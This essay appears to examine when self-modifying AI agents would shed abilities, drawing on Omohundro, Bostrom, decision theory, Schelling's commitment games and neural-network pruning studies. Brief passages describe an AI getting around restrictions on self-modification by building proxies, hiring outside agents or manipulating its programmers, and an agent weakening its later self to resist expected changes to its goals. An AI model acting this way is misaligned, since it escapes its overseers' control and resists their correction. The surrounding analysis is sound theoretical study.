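# When goal-directed self-modification makes an agent less capable

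## Why agents are expected to improve themselves, and what shrinking would mean

Some AI agents can change their own code, weights, memory, tools or goals, which is usually called self-modification. Writers on advanced AI have mostly expected such agents to make themselves more capable, because ability helps with almost any goal. But a system can also become smaller, narrower or worse at learning by pursuing a goal. A common example is the larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) mentions the larva in a footnote as an example of an agent that does better with less intelligence when intelligence has drawbacks.

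The biology is more complicated than Bostrom's footnote suggests. Most of the larva's neurons do disappear, but its central nervous system has fewer than 100, and some of its other cells become neurons in the adult, according to *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* (Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026). The cerebral ganglion, which Bostrom says the larva digests, is part of the adult brain and develops during metamorphosis, according to *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization* (Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues, 2026). The blog NeuroDojo (2008) quotes two biologists, Mackie and Burighel, who describe the adult's brain as about ten times larger than the larva's. The adult brain helps control how fast the animal takes in and expels water, according to The Transmitter's *The fox, the shrew,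 and you*. So the sea squirt swaps one set of abilities for another. The larva also doesn't decide to do this, since natural selection produced its development. The example still conveys Bostrom's point about cost, but it is poor evidence about what an agent would choose to do to itself.

### The argument for self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the case for self-improvement in a series of talks and papers. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, defines an AI as a system that has goals and takes actions to make those goals more likely. A sufficiently powerful system can also act to change itself. Most actions help once, whereas an improvement to the system makes every later action more effective. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that discovering and installing an improvement takes effort only once, while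 the benefit lasts for the rest of the system's life, so the system gains more the sooner it acts. This reasoning applies whatever the goal is, so a chess robot, Omohundro's standing example, has the same reason to improve itself as a machine that proves theorems.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls self-improvement a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He does not expect simple restrictions to prevent it. In the Stanford talk, he suggests that a system without access to its own source code could build a proxy with the new design or hire outside agents to act for it.

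Bostrom builds on this work but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, he notes, even though filing them serves many human goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such goal he proposes is cognitive enhancement, meaning an agent's improvement of its own reasoning or knowledge. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make the agent more likely to achieve its final goal.

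For knowledge, Bostrom cites a result from decision theory. The value of a piece of information I is the expected utility of choosing well with it, minus the expected utility of choosing well without it. In symbols, with U for utility and a for the available actions:

V(I) = E[maxₐ E(U | a, I)] − maxₐ E(U | a)

This quantity is never negative, because an agent that learns something can always ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. It is zero if the information would not change any decision. Bostrom warns that the model assumes the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and other agents cannot see what it knows, and that these idealizations often fail in practice. The formula also leaves out the resources needed to get the information and keep it.

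In Omohundro's account, a self-improving system already has a reason to make some of its parts smaller. In the Stanford talk, he considers two programs that share a fixed amount of memory S. If the programs receive s₁ and s₂, with s₁ + s₂ = S, and take times T₁(s₁) and T₂(s₂) to run, the total time is lowest where T₁′(s₁) = T₂′(s₂). At that point, a little more memory would speed up either program by the same amount. At any other split, the system can save time by moving memory from one program to the other. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to every part of a system.

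Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, extends the principle to what a system remembers. He says the sole purpose of a memory is to help with future decisions. A system that once met a tiger should store what it learned in full, because the lesson could save it later. It might compress less useful memories and forget some altogether. "Self-improvement" in this sense therefore means using the available resources to achieve more of the goal. That will often involve new abilities, but the argument does not require every ability to grow.

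### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom says only that improvements in intelligence "tend to" help, and he describes several situations where an agent would have no use for them.

Some kinds of rationality are useless for a given goal. Bostrom's example is protection against a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favorable to an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probability but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro treats weaknesses of this kind as a strong reason for a system to make itself fully rational. Bostrom replies that an agent loses little by keeping the inconsistency if it never bets or expects to meet no clever bookmakers. They may disagree less than this suggests, because Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that a system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources.

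An agent may also have reliable expert advice, in which case it has little need for knowledge and intelligence of its own. Acquiring them takes time and effort, and keeping them in use takes storage and processing. If these demands are high enough, the agent will prefer to have less of both. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example.

The remaining exceptions depend on the agent's values and on other agents. An agent's final goals can include not knowing certain facts, as when someone avoids hearing how a novel ends. An agent may also gain from ignorance when it needs to make a binding commitment, send a signal to others, or satisfy other people's preferences about what it knows. Bostrom observes that all these reasons for ignorance are common in human life.

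Bostrom mentions in passing a more extreme case, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists similar "pathological cases", including an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. These cases show that the thesis cannot hold for every conceivable goal, though Bostrom never claimed that it did. They reveal little about agents with ordinary goals, because the preference for less intelligence or fewer resources is part of the goal itself.

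Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement is worth most to an agent that meets two conditions. Its goals are fairly unbounded, so it can always use more of what it wants, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future to suit its preferences. "At least in this special case", Bostrom writes, a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. This claim is much stronger than his general one and rests on much stronger assumptions.

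A modest goal does not by itself remove an agent's incentive to expand. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to recount them, becoming slightly more certain each time, as long as it didn't have to give up anything that matters to it. Bostrom's example concerns resources, but the same reasoning seems to apply to intelligence. The size of the goal matters less than whether the agent would have to give up something it values in order to grow.

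### Capability, capacity and plasticity

An agent that has "shrunk" could have lost capability, capacity or plasticity. *Capability* is what it can do, measured by its performance on a stated range of tasks. *Capacity* is what it has to work with, such as parameters, memory, tools and the range of functions it can represent. *Plasticity* is its ability to learn from further training.

An agent can lose capacity without losing capability. Omohundro points out in the Stanford talk that a programmer can implement the same function as an enormous lookup table, which stores every answer in advance, or as a much smaller program that works out each answer. Replacing the table with the program frees a lot of memory without changing any answers. The program will be slower, so whether the agent is still as capable depends on whether the stated tasks have a time limit.

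Adding capacity can also reduce capability. Omohundro cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software engineering, for the observation that adding programmers to a project often makes it take longer. A program with spare memory avoids this problem because it can leave the memory unused. Whether extra capacity does harm depends on whether the system can ignore it or must spend effort coordinating it.

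Plasticity can change without visibly affecting current performance. Two networks might score the same on every test today, yet one might gain far less from the next round of training.

### How a system becomes less capable

A system can lose ability in more than one way, and Omohundro's chess robot can illustrate them. Suppose the robot also plays checkers, but its goal counts only the chess games it wins. It deletes its checkers routine to make room for a deeper chess search, and so wins more chess games. This is *shedding*, which means removing capacity or capability because doing so raises the score.

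Now suppose the robot deletes nothing and trains on chess, but the training overwrites some of the parameters it used to play checkers. It gets worse at checkers, and this does not help it win at chess. This is *erosion*, a loss of capability as an unintended side effect of optimizing for something else.

The last possibility is that the agent, through poor reasoning or a faulty search, mistakenly removes something its goal requires. For example, after a run of short games, the robot concludes that it no longer needs its knowledge of endgames, deletes it, and starts to lose long games.

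A rough test is to imagine restoring the lost ability without giving the robot more memory or time. If the robot had shed the ability, its score would fall, because the ability would crowd out something more useful. If the ability had eroded, the score would stay about the same, as long as there was room for both games. If the deletion was an error, the score would rise. Real cases can be mixed, especially when a system has so little room that learning one task always displaces another.

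The test also depends on whose score one uses. In the AGI-08 talk, Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its win register as large as possible. Such a robot could stop playing and increase the number directly. Its chess skill would then be useless by its own score, and deleting that skill to save memory would be shedding. The designer, who wanted a good chess player, would call it a disaster. The robot's goal is an extreme case of a *narrow objective*, a goal or score that depends on only a small part of what the system can do.

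An ability may also be worth keeping for later. The checkers routine may be useless now but valuable next year, and the value of keeping it for that possibility is its *option value*. Omohundro contrasts evolution, which corrects only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, with a self-improving system, which considers every situation it might face. If he is right, a self-improving agent should be slower than natural selection to discard an ability it does not currently need. But this assumes that the agent forecasts its needs well, and an agent that forecasts badly could still discard an ability it will need by mistake.

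The convergence thesis is about what agents would choose, so the most direct evidence comes from agents that modify themselves. An agent can do this without access to its own code. *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes indirect methods such as building a new agent with the preferred code or manipulating the programmers. Manipulated programmers make the edit, but the agent has chosen it, so it makes sense to class the result as self-modification. The entry also describes a less clear case, in which an AI optimizing for one outcome changes an internal property that affects that outcome, without having any model of the connection.

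An *outside optimizer* is a designer, training process or search procedure that alters a system from outside. Most cases in machine learning involve one. If an engineer removes half of a network's parameters and it still scores well on a test, this shows that a smaller network can achieve that score, but not that the network would have removed the parameters itself, given the chance. Such cases are relevant to self-modification only by analogy.

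An agent that declines to improve itself keeps the abilities it has, so it is not shrinking. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, tests the thesis on people and finds that they do not often try to become more rational, and that some specifically avoid it. That may count against a universal drive to self-improvement, but a person who skips a statistics course has not lost any ability. Bostrom also lists reasons why a superintelligent agent without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped, such as foreseeing no use for it or fearing that it would help rebels.

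Several of Bostrom's exceptions support only this weaker outcome. An agent with good advisers may be indifferent to its own intelligence, but indifference is no reason to get rid of it. The effort of learning something is a reason not to learn it, but an agent that has already learned it cannot get the effort back by forgetting. Storage and processing are different, because an ability uses them for as long as the agent keeps it.

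## When having fewer abilities pays: running costs and other agents

An ability that takes up storage and processing for as long as an agent keeps it can come to use more resources than its benefits justify. Whether the agent should then remove it depends on how likely the agent is to need it again and how hard it would be to regain. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how these factors trade off, showing the direction of each effect but not its size in any real system.

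### A model of running costs

Suppose an agent with capacity c earns R(1 − e^(−c)) each period and pays 5c to keep that capacity running. R is the most the agent could earn with unlimited capacity. Its payoff is:

payoff = R(1 − e^(−c)) − 5c

Each extra unit of capacity adds less to earnings than the one before but costs the same. The agent should therefore add capacity until a little more would earn exactly what it costs. That happens where Re^(−c) = 5, so the best capacity is c = ln(R/5).

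When R is 100, the best capacity is about 3.0. The agent earns 95, pays 15 and is left with about 80. If demand for its work collapses and R drops to 10, an agent that stays at 3.0 earns only 9.5, still pays 15, and loses about 5.5 per period. The best capacity is now about 0.69, which brings in 5, costs about 3.5 and leaves about 1.5. If R fell below 5, the best capacity would be zero.

The agent loses capability as well as capacity when it shrinks. At a capacity of 3.0 it captures 95% of the value available in the task, and at 0.69 it captures only half. It is still better off after shrinking, so this is a case of shedding.

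So far the agent knows that R will stay at 10. Suppose instead that R may return to 100, with probability q, before the agent can rebuild. Its payoffs for the period are then:

| | R stays at 10 | R returns to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep capacity at 3.0 | −5.5 | 80.0 |
| Shed to 0.69 | 1.5 | 46.5 |

Shedding gains about 7.0 if R stays low and loses about 33.5 if R returns. If q is the probability that R returns, shedding is better on average only when 7.0(1 − q) is greater than 33.5q, so q must be below about 0.17. Even if R is four times as likely to stay low as to return (q = 0.2), the agent should keep the capacity it isn't using.

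That comparison allows only two capacities. An agent that could choose any capacity would pick the best one for the expected value of R, which is 10 + 90q. With q at 0.17, it would choose about 1.6 and average about 12.4, compared with about 9.3 at either of the original two. It would shed some capacity whenever q was below 1, but would go down to 0.69 only if q were zero. Not every ability can be partly shed in this way, since half a checkers routine, for example, may be useless.

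When an ability takes many resources to run but few to store, an agent has a much stronger reason to switch it off than to delete it. Suppose the agent can switch off the extra 2.3 units, archive them for 0.5 each per period, and restore them instantly if R returns. Deleting them instead would save only about 1.2 in a quiet period and would lose 33.5 if R returned, so deletion is worthwhile only when q is below about 0.03. Software agents will often be in this position, because a skill stored on a disk uses no processing.

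Easier rebuilding has the opposite effect. If the agent could immediately restore its old capacity for 7.0, it could lose at most that much by shedding capacity, and the threshold would rise to 0.5. If rebuilding were free, the agent could shed capacity whatever the value of q. The shedding would also matter less, because the agent could reverse it at any time.

A long horizon can raise or lower the threshold. If the agent knows that the next five periods will be quiet, shedding now saves about 35. This exceeds the 33.5 it would lose in one good period afterward, so it should shed even if R is certain to return. But if R might return next period and then stay at 100 for ten periods, and the agent can never rebuild, shedding now risks a loss of 335. Waiting one more period loses only 7.0 and keeps the choice open, so the agent should wait unless q is below about 0.02.

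Uncertainty about future tasks favors abilities with many uses. If the extra capacity serves only one task, which has a 5% chance of returning, the agent should shed it. If it serves four such tasks, each with an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one returns is about 19%, and the agent should keep it. So an agent with reason to shed abilities will probably shed specialized ones before general ones.

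The same comparison can apply to an agent's goals. Bostrom notes that storing or processing part of a utility function might use a lot of resources relative to the chance that the part will ever affect a decision. The agent then has a reason to simplify its goals and may "trash" that part.

### How resource balance removes a part

The price of capacity is an input to the model. In many systems there is no outside price, but giving memory to one part leaves less for the others. The resource balance principle covers this case. At the best split, a little more of the resource would help every part equally. Omohundro applies the principle to memory, learning time and the accuracy of each calculation, and also to biology. If larger lungs would help an animal more than a larger heart, the animal would do better with larger lungs and a smaller heart.

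Omohundro's derivation assumes that every part receives something. A standard extension covers parts that receive nothing. Let uᵢ(rᵢ) be what part i contributes when it receives an amount rᵢ, let the amounts add up to a fixed total S, and assume that each part has diminishing returns. The best allocation satisfies two conditions:

- uᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ for every part that receives some of the resource
- uᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every part that receives none

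Here λ is the value to the whole system of a little more of the resource, and it plays the same role as the price of 5 in the first model. If a part would produce less than λ from even its first small amount of the resource, the system does best to give it none. That part may still be useful. It "earns less than it costs" only in the sense that the resource would do more good elsewhere.

For example, suppose a chess robot also plays checkers, and the two routines share a fixed amount of capacity. With c units of capacity, chess earns 100(1 − e^(−c)) and checkers earns 10(1 − e^(−c)). If the robot has 2 units, it should give both to chess, because more capacity would still improve chess at a rate of about 13.5 per unit, while checkers would start at only 10. If it has 4 units, it should give about 3.15 to chess and 0.85 to checkers, at which point a little more capacity would help either game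 equally. Checkers becomes worth having once the total passes about 2.3 units.

Shedding of this kind is therefore a response to scarcity, and an agent that can easily get more resources has less reason to do it. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to try to acquire resources, which would tend to protect their less valuable parts. The abstract of Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, lists efficiency and resource acquisition among four natural drives of such systems. The two drives can conflict over a part like the checkers routine, and whether the agent keeps it depends on how easily it can get new capacity.

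A part that does nothing until it has some minimum amount of memory needs a different test. The system should keep such a part only if its total contribution is greater than what the same resources would contribute elsewhere. Many software skills are probably like this, so a system may delete them entirely when resources are scarce.

Working out the best allocation also uses resources. Omohundro treats decisions about a program as economic decisions, and says that at some point acting is worth more than further deliberation. A system could therefore keep a wasteful part if finding and removing it would use more resources than the part wastes. He also expects a system to learn from past problems which ones it is likely to face. If its experience is unrepresentative, it can follow the balance rule exactly and still delete something it will soon need.

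### Free information

In both models, an agent sheds an ability because keeping it has a downside. When there is no downside, the theory strongly favors keeping it. The best-known result of this kind concerns information and comes from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

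Good imagines an agent that can either choose an act now or first make a free observation. Write f(j, k) for what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases where the observation has result k. An agent that acts now must pick one act for all the results, so it gets the larger value of Σₖ f(j, k) over all acts j. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result. Good's theorem compares the two:

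Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side minus the right side is the value of information that Bostrom describes. It cannot be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

In the cost model, suppose the agent doesn't know q but thinks it equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.30. The average is 0.16, just below the threshold, so the agent sheds capacity and gains about 0.5 on average compared with keeping it. If it could find out the true value first, it would shed capacity at 0.02 and keep it at 0.30. Its average gain would rise to about 3.1, so the information is worth about 2.6. The agent would therefore do well to investigate before deleting anything, as long as investigating lowers its payoff by less than 2.6.

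Good's argument also covers what an agent already knows. He suggests treating existing evidence as a record, so that consulting it counts as an observation. If consulting a memory uses no time or other resources, the agent can expect to do at least as well with it as without it. An agent that meets Good's conditions could therefore benefit from forgetting only if storing or searching its memories used some of these resources.

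Those demanding conditions require that the observation be free, that the agent expect its later self to update its beliefs correctly and then maximize expected utility, and that learning the answer not change how good the outcomes are. The last condition fails for a reader who learns how a crime novel ends, one of the cases in the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

Other counterexamples in the post involve someone who predicts what the agent will do. In one, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes the agent would take without evidence about either, and has put $1 in that box. A friend who saw this offers the agent a note about which box has the money, and the agent thinks the note is 90% likely to be accurate. Without the note, the agent can expect $1. If it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

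In another example, the agent can check whether it is raining before it chooses between a black box and a white one. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to check, or $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't check, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it does check, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by its original beliefs. Both examples assume causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, so the agent cannot treat checking as a way to change what is already in the boxes.

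There are also more general challenges to the theorem. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad*, show that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible decision theories for such beliefs. An agent has an imprecise belief if, for example, it can say only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.30. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false. They propose instead that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and on their view looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

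An agent with precise beliefs, an ordinary task and nobody trying to predict it can still expect to do at least as well with free information as without it, so none of this is a general reason to prefer ignorance. The counterexamples suggest where to look for exceptions, and two of them depend on another agent.

### Flexibility and commitment

Similar reasoning applies to abilities, which add options rather than information. An agent that can play two games can always choose to play only one. Economists study this by asking how people rank menus, the sets of options they will choose from later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, analyzes people who consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. They may also strictly prefer a combination of menus to any one of them alone.

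This makes sense if the person doesn't yet know what they will want. Kreps's representation values a menu A as though the person will learn which of several states s they are in and then choose the best item for that state:

V(A) = Σₛ max over x in A of U(x, s)

A chess robot that might face either a chess or a checkers opponent would value having routines for both games more than having only one. If it knew it would face only chess opponents, the checkers routine would add nothing to the value of its menu of options, but in Kreps's framework an extra option never reduces that value.

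Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study people who may prefer the smaller menu. In their example, someone who wants a vegetarian lunch knows in the morning that they will crave a hamburger by noon. They might go to a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer say a person has a preference for commitment if they strictly prefer some part of a menu to the whole menu. They represent the value of a menu as:

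U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u ranks the options as the person would if they could commit in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. For example, suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 0 for the vegetarian meal and 3 for the hamburger. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10. A menu with both is worth 7, because the person still chooses the vegetarian meal but has to resist the hamburger. A menu with only the hamburger is worth 4. If the hamburger's temptation rose from 3 to 8, the person would give in, and the menu with both would be worth only 4.

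In Kreps's theory, combining two menus can produce one that is better than either. Gul and Pesendorfer instead assume that the combined menu's value lies between those of the original two, because the worse menu can add temptation but nothing useful. Their framework leaves out the uncertainty about future wants that makes flexibility valuable in Kreps's theory. A real agent could face both uncertainty and temptation, so an extra ability might be useful if the agent's wants change but also be a source of temptation.

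The difference matters for self-modifying agents because temptation is a reason to give up an ability that uses no resources, even when no other agent is involved. Gul and Pesendorfer note that a standard decision-maker, who feels no temptation, judges a menu only by its best item, so it would gain nothing by removing an option that used no resources. An artificial agent might resemble the person at lunch if one part of the system kept prompting actions that another part had to use effort to override.

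An agent could also expect its preferences to change. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their theory with an older one by the economist Robert Strotz, in which a person wants one thing now and will want something else later, so the earlier self limits the later self's options to get its own way. The later self may lose in Strotz's theory, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's the person is unambiguously better off without the temptation. An agent that expected someone to change its goals could have a reason like Strotz's to leave its later self with fewer abilities, because the loss would serve its current goals, though not its later ones.

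### Giving up an ability in front of others

Other agents can make it harmful to have an option, even for someone who feels no temptation and whose preferences never change. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argues that bargainers can sometimes control an opponent by limiting their own freedom of choice. In one of his examples, two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for only one. Each driver would rather the other backed up, and either will back up if sure that the other won't.

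Game theorists usually study this problem as the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are invented, with the agent's first and the other driver's second:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In each of the two stable outcomes, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the rules favor neither outcome. If the drivers have no way to settle who swerves, they may choose at random. In the equilibrium where both do so, each swerves half the time, they crash a quarter of the time, and each gets 2 on average.

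Now suppose the agent removes its steering wheel in full view of the other driver, an example used in *Strategic moves and commitment*. The agent can then only go straight. The other driver gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves. The agent gets 4, its best possible outcome, because it has lost the ability to swerve.

The loss doesn't help if the other driver doesn't see it, because the other driver then behaves as before. If that means swerving half the time, the agent averages 2 by going straight, the same as with a working wheel. If the other driver goes straight, the agent crashes and gets 0, when it could have swerved and got 1. An agent with a working wheel can already choose to go straight, so an unseen loss only removes an option. Schelling calls such a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it.

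If both drivers remove their steering wheels, they crash and both get 0. Schelling describes the same danger in bargaining by letter. A binding offer takes effect when its writer signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each side may therefore sign before hearing from the other, which can bind them to incompatible demands.

The option to remove a wheel can leave both drivers worse off even if neither is sure to use it. Suppose they decide at the same moment whether to remove their wheels, then see each other's choice and play the game. If only one removes the wheel, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 0, and if neither does, each averages 2 as before. This is another game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each removes the wheel two-thirds of the time and averages about 1.3 instead of 2, and the chance of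 a crash rises from 25% to about 47%. In this game, giving up an ability helps an agent that can do it first and be seen to do it, but it doesn't help agents in general.

Whether the agent without a wheel has lost or gained power depends on how power is defined. It could previously guarantee itself at least 1 by swerving, whatever the other driver did, but now it can guarantee nothing. By that measure it has lost power, and it has also lost capability, since it can no longer steer. But it has more influence over what the other driver does, and it can expect 4 instead of 2. That gain depends on the other driver noticing the missing wheel and responding sensibly. If the other driver were asleep, removing the wheel would only hurt the agent. The agent would also be unable to steer for the rest of the journey, so it would prefer a way of committing that affected only this encounter.

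Many of the commitments Schelling describes change incentives without removing abilities. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. The buyer can still pay $17,000, but doing so would now cost $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. If the seller understands this, they will take the $16,000. The bet works only if the seller can't pay the third party to cancel it.

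Other examples come closer to a real loss of ability. Union leaders may stir up their members before a wage negotiation until they can no longer persuade the members to accept less, although Schelling warns that an observer can seldom tell whether such a move is deliberate. Someone known to be unreachable also has an advantage, because the other side's commitment can't deter a person who never hears about it. Schelling adds that a threat can't deter an opponent who isn't intelligent enough to understand it. Becoming smarter could therefore make such an agent easier to exploit.

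An agent that can rewrite itself might be able to make credible commitments without giving up any abilities. Bostrom suggests that it could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. It could then still break a promise but would no longer want to. If it could do this convincingly, changing its goals would often be better than removing an ability, since it could keep the ability for other uses. It would have a reason to remove the ability if others could verify a missing skill more easily than a goal.

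That kind of check is difficult to do on software. *Strategic moves and commitment* says that an effective commitment must be observable to others and irreversible. An agent that deletes a skill but keeps a hidden copy meets neither condition. Others would have to be confident that no backup existed and that the agent could not quickly relearn the skill. If the agent can easily rebuild the skill, shedding it is safer when the aim is to use fewer resources, but nearly useless when the aim is to show others that it can't go back on a commitment.

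## Pruning and compressing trained networks

Under the resource balance principle, a system short of memory should take it from the parts that contribute least. Engineers do something similar when they compress trained neural networks to fit on cheaper hardware or use less energy. These networks often have far more parameters than their tasks require. In nearly all of this work, people choose the target size and an outside optimizer shrinks the network, so the results apply to self-modification only by analogy. But they include detailed measurements of how much a network can lose and which abilities it loses first.

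### How pruning and quantization work

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. The usual procedure is:

1. Score every weight, or every larger part such as a layer, by how much it seems to matter.
2. Remove the parts with the lowest scores.
3. Train what remains, so that the surviving weights can compensate.
4. Repeat until the network is small enough or its performance drops too far.

The simplest score is a weight's size, because a weight near zero has little effect on the output. Methods for large language models usually also run sample text through the network. The Wanda method multiplies each weight's size by the strength of the signals that reach it. The SparseGPT method looks for a smaller set of weights that leaves each layer's output almost unchanged. As Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACE-Compression*, it minimizes

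‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weights, Ŵ is the pruned version, and X is the layer's inputs on the sample text. Engineers often apply these methods in a single pass and skip the retraining, which is expensive for a large model.

Pruning can also remove whole layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) scores each layer by comparing its output with its input. If the two are very similar, the layer does little and can be removed first.

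Scores of this kind depend on the sample text. A weight that matters only for Swahili may look useless on a sample of English. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) chose samples to suit the task, which improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50% in relative terms. An agent that pruned itself using records of its recent work might remove an ability simply because it had not used it lately.

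Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of values. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the space needed to about a quarter, but each weight can then take only 16 values instead of up to 65,536.

### Winning tickets

By 2018, researchers could often remove more than 90% of a network's weights without reducing its accuracy. They had less success training an equally small network from the start. Frankle and Carbin investigated why in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained the smaller network again. They repeated this process, removing a further share of the weights each time.

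They tested small networks that classify handwritten digits or simple photographs. They repeatedly found subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, with at most 10–20% of the original weights that matched the original's accuracy without needing more training steps. In one digit classifier, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its best validation score 38% sooner than the full network did. The advantage disappeared only when 3.6% of the weights remained, and even then the subnetwork performed about as well as the original.

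That classifier could therefore lose most of its capacity without becoming less capable at the task it had learned. The starting values mattered a great deal, however. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random values, the small networks learned more slowly, and their accuracy fell below the original's once about 21% of the weights remained. The winning tickets' accuracy didn't fall below the original's until about 3% remained.

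Frankle and Carbin conjecture, but do not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks, so at least one is likely to have initial weights that train well. If they are right, capacity that a network no longer needs after training helped it learn. An agent that discarded its spare capacity after mastering one task could still do that task well but have more difficulty learning the next one. These experiments cannot show whether this happens, because each network learned a single task.

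### What an average score can hide

Overall accuracy doesn't show which answers a network gets right. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined individual answers from 30 networks trained at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.02%, but accuracy in 372 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The relative losses were larger than the relative gains and fell on fewer classes.

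About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass their significance threshold by chance, so the 58 classes they found after mild quantization to 16 bits are weak evidence of any effect. The 372 classes, and the 637 they found with 90% of the weights removed, are far too many to be chance. Quantization to 8 bits affected 119 to 144 classes, depending on the method, so it seems to do less uneven damage than heavy pruning.

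The photographs that pruned and unpruned networks classified differently were more often hard to classify or badly labelled. The unpruned ImageNet network classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all the test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample. They judged that about 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. Pruning therefore made the network less skilled on hard images, but part of the damage was a change in the network's output on images whose official label was doubtful.

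### Which abilities of language models fail first

A language model has many more abilities than an image classifier, so an average score can hide more losses. Von Rad and colleagues compared several ways of compressing Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The table gives the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

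| Version of the model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.38 | 76.80 |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ method) | 61.36 | 71.57 |
| Half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | 48.33 | 36.92 |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda) | 40.59 | 19.48 |
| Half the layers removed, then trained to imitate the original | 60.87 | 29.95 |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row, where the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score but lost more than half of its GSM8K score. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression tends to preserve knowledge but damage reasoning, instruction-following and multilingual performance.

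The format of the tests exaggerates the difference between the pruned models' losses in knowledge and reasoning. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The Wanda version kept about two-thirds of the original's MMLU score, but only about 43% of the original's margin above chance. It kept 25% of the original's score on GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps. Reasoning still declined more, but the model also lost a good deal of knowledge.

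Quantization does little harm until the number of bits gets very low. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models that work through a problem at length before answering. With the best methods, storing weights in 4 bits usually lowered accuracy by about 1% or less, while storing them in 3 bits risked a drop of 3% or more. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on easy ones. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* finds a similar pattern, and its losses can exceed 6 to 10 points on the hardest problems in a mathematics test.

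Pruning also easily damages a model's ability to do tasks with several requirements. Ning and colleagues removed two of every four neighboring weights from another version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on prompts containing instructions that a program could check. The share of instructions it followed fell from 82% to 53%, and the share of prompts where it followed every instruction fell from 75% to 39%.

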